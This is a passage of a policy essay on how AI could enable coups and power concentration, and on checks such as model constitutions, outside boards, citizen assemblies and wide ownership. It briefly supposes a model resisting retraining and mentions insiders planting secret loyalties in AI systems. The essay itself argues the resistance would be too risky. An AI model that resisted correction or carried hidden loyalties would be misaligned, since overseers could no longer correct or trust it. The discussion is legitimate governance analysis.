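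If AI systems can do these jobs, a ruler can replace people who might refuse orders with machines that will obey. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could lead to a coup. A head of state could openly fill the army and the civil service with systems loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would keep after the army or the government had bought them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else.

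When a plot needs fewer participants, fewer people have the chance to stop it. Suppose a plot fails if any participant warns the authorities, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. A warning is almost certain with 1,000 participants, but the chance falls to about 10 percent with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another.

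This undermines most of the restraints that have worked on rulers. Myerson's captains, for instance, could hold their leader to his promises because he could not win a battle without them. The change would probably be gradual, since AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs, and people still supply most of these. But a ruler could escape these restraints while still depending on some people, as long as he no longer depended on those who would object.

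### Models that refuse to help their makers

AI systems that replace soldiers could also refuse orders, as soldiers might. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build AI systems that will not assist a coup and let auditors check them for secret loyalties. Anthropic has tried the first. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have, instructs Claude not to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

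Hall welcomes the sentiment but denies that the document is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it whenever it likes. He compares the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who supported religious tolerance and wrote philosophy. Frederick's successors were free to abandon his principles because he had left no institution that could enforce them. A new chief executive or a takeover could likewise lead Anthropic to abandon its principles.

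The document's two main aims make this hard to fix through the model's own values. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with a seizure of power, but also to accept human oversight, including correction and retraining. Claude could therefore refuse an illegitimate order but be unable to stop the company from training a replacement that would obey. A model that resisted retraining would prevent this, but nobody could correct it if its own values turned out to be wrong. Few people would accept that risk to guard against the company.

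Such instructions may still slow an abuse. To get round them, a chief executive would need engineers to retrain the model and colleagues to keep quiet about it, and every extra participant might talk. The protection this gives depends on whether outsiders can check which instructions and training data the company really used. If they can't, a few trusted engineers might be enough to retrain the model in secret.

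As a remedy, Hall proposes a board of five to seven people from outside the company, whose only task would be to prevent an AI dictatorship. They would have a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. They could also delay the deployment of a model by 90 days, either by their own vote or after a petition from employees. Hall adds that the enforcer need not be a government and gives the example of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms.

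In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) treats the same board as a warning. She recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. It had received more than $200 million, but the company that created it also decided what it could review. She expects the same weakness in a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body modelled on Wall Street's industry-funded regulator. Hall's board would be stronger than Meta's if its contract covered every deployment and the company could not amend it alone, but the company that most needs such a contract would probably not sign it.

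### Randomly chosen citizens

An assembly chosen by lot, rather than the companies, could set the rules. Taiwan came close to this in 2024, when its digital ministry recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to discuss fraudulent advertisements made with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Many participants at first wanted the law to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms work. Support for that fell by 27.5 percentage points after they considered the disadvantages, while almost nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Stanger reports that within months the government put their concerns into a law that made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements.

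In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. Because the participants were roughly representative of the adult population, this was a reasonable way to learn what people with no stake in the company wanted from its product.

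The Taiwanese citizens influenced the law because a ministry had convened them and the state could give orders to the platforms. The American participants could only advise a company that remained free to train its next model differently. Neither group could decide who should control the technology, just as British Columbia's assembly could not discuss the powers of the government that created it. A controller could sincerely ask a random sample how his systems should answer questions about religion without ever asking whether he should control those systems.

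### What outsiders can still demand

Governments, suppliers and employees can impose conditions on those who control AI, without being invited to, if they can withhold something the controllers need. In late 2026, AI companies still needed chips, electricity, staff and permission to operate. In a modest example of this leverage, attorneys general kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control.

Forethought's note on world government describes terms that a coalition of democratic countries might demand from the first AGI project. Each country's share of the votes would be based on its size at the start and then stay fixed. If votes changed with population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, a more extreme version of the imbalance in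 the US Senate.

Another reason to fix the weights before anyone has AGI is that countries know their present populations but can't be sure how much each will contribute to the project or need from it. The arrangement would still favour whoever was in the coalition. Forethought defends this partly because the United States would not accept a global democracy, and partly by comparing how many people the project would represent. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number by 100 million, while moving from there to everyone alive multiplies it by only about 80. That is a good argument against autocracy, but it treats the exclusion of most living people as a minor matter, and those people would have reason to disagree.

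### Cheap sharing and wide ownership

Even if outsiders fail to impose anything, a controller might still share because AI has made sharing cheap. If world output grew a hundredfold and he could keep all of it, 2 percent would be enough to give everyone else a combined income of twice what the whole world earns now.

Even a selfish controller might pay that for safety. Suppose the payment would prevent a revolt that would leave him with 1 percent of his wealth. With linear utility, he should pay if the chance of revolt is above about 2 percent. With logarithmic utility, a 0.4 percent chance is enough. In the earlier model, a controller who was 99 percent sure of ruling refused to share, but sharing in that model cost him almost half of his income.

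This is the best selfish reason for generosity after the race is over, but it has two limits. First, a controller whose machines could put down any revolt would gain nothing in return for his generosity. Second, a controller in a rich world could give away money with little sacrifice, but giving other people the means to remove him would put all of his wealth at risk. He might therefore make them comfortable but keep them dependent, with no way to make him continue the payments.

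The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, published in 2025, would give people a legal claim instead of a gift. Private companies would develop AGI under the regulation of their host government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. A dangerous step would then need the support of both the company and the government, whereas in a state project like the Manhattan Project the government could decide alone. Founders and investors would also resist the model less than nationalization, because they would keep their stakes.

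Critics find it unfair that people who raised the risk to everyone would collect the largest rewards. Defenders reply that founders and investors followed the existing rules and that governments could still tax them more, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on gains above a trillion dollars. A more serious problem is that poor people would be left out. If shares rise a thousandfold, a $1,000 investment becomes $1 million, but people with no savings to invest receive nothing. Governments could buy shares for their citizens through public pension funds, but poor countries could afford fewer.

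Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their rights. Forethought warns that once a company had AGI, its chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or ignore them. Wide ownership could still help before then, because millions of shareholders and dozens of governments would have a financial reason to object early. But they would need votes as well as dividends, and founders often keep special shares that let them outvote everyone else.

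### Controllers who want to be fair

Some controllers may not need a selfish reason to accept constraints. Havel's group gave up an election law that would have helped it, and people in AI have long worried about their own power. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Brockman and Altman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

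A controller's professed concern for fairness deserves some credit, because someone who could do as he liked would have little reason to pretend. But he may sincerely confuse fairness with his own continued control. Altman recalled in 2025 that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought AI should be in the hands of "a few trusted people", and presumably most of them would have included themselves.

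A fair-minded controller who keeps all the power in order to use it well may leave it to a successor who doesn't share his intentions. He can do more for fairness by giving some of that power to people he cannot dismiss. Brockman and Sutskever made much the same case to Musk while he still needed their agreement, and he left OpenAI's board a few months later without the control he had wanted.
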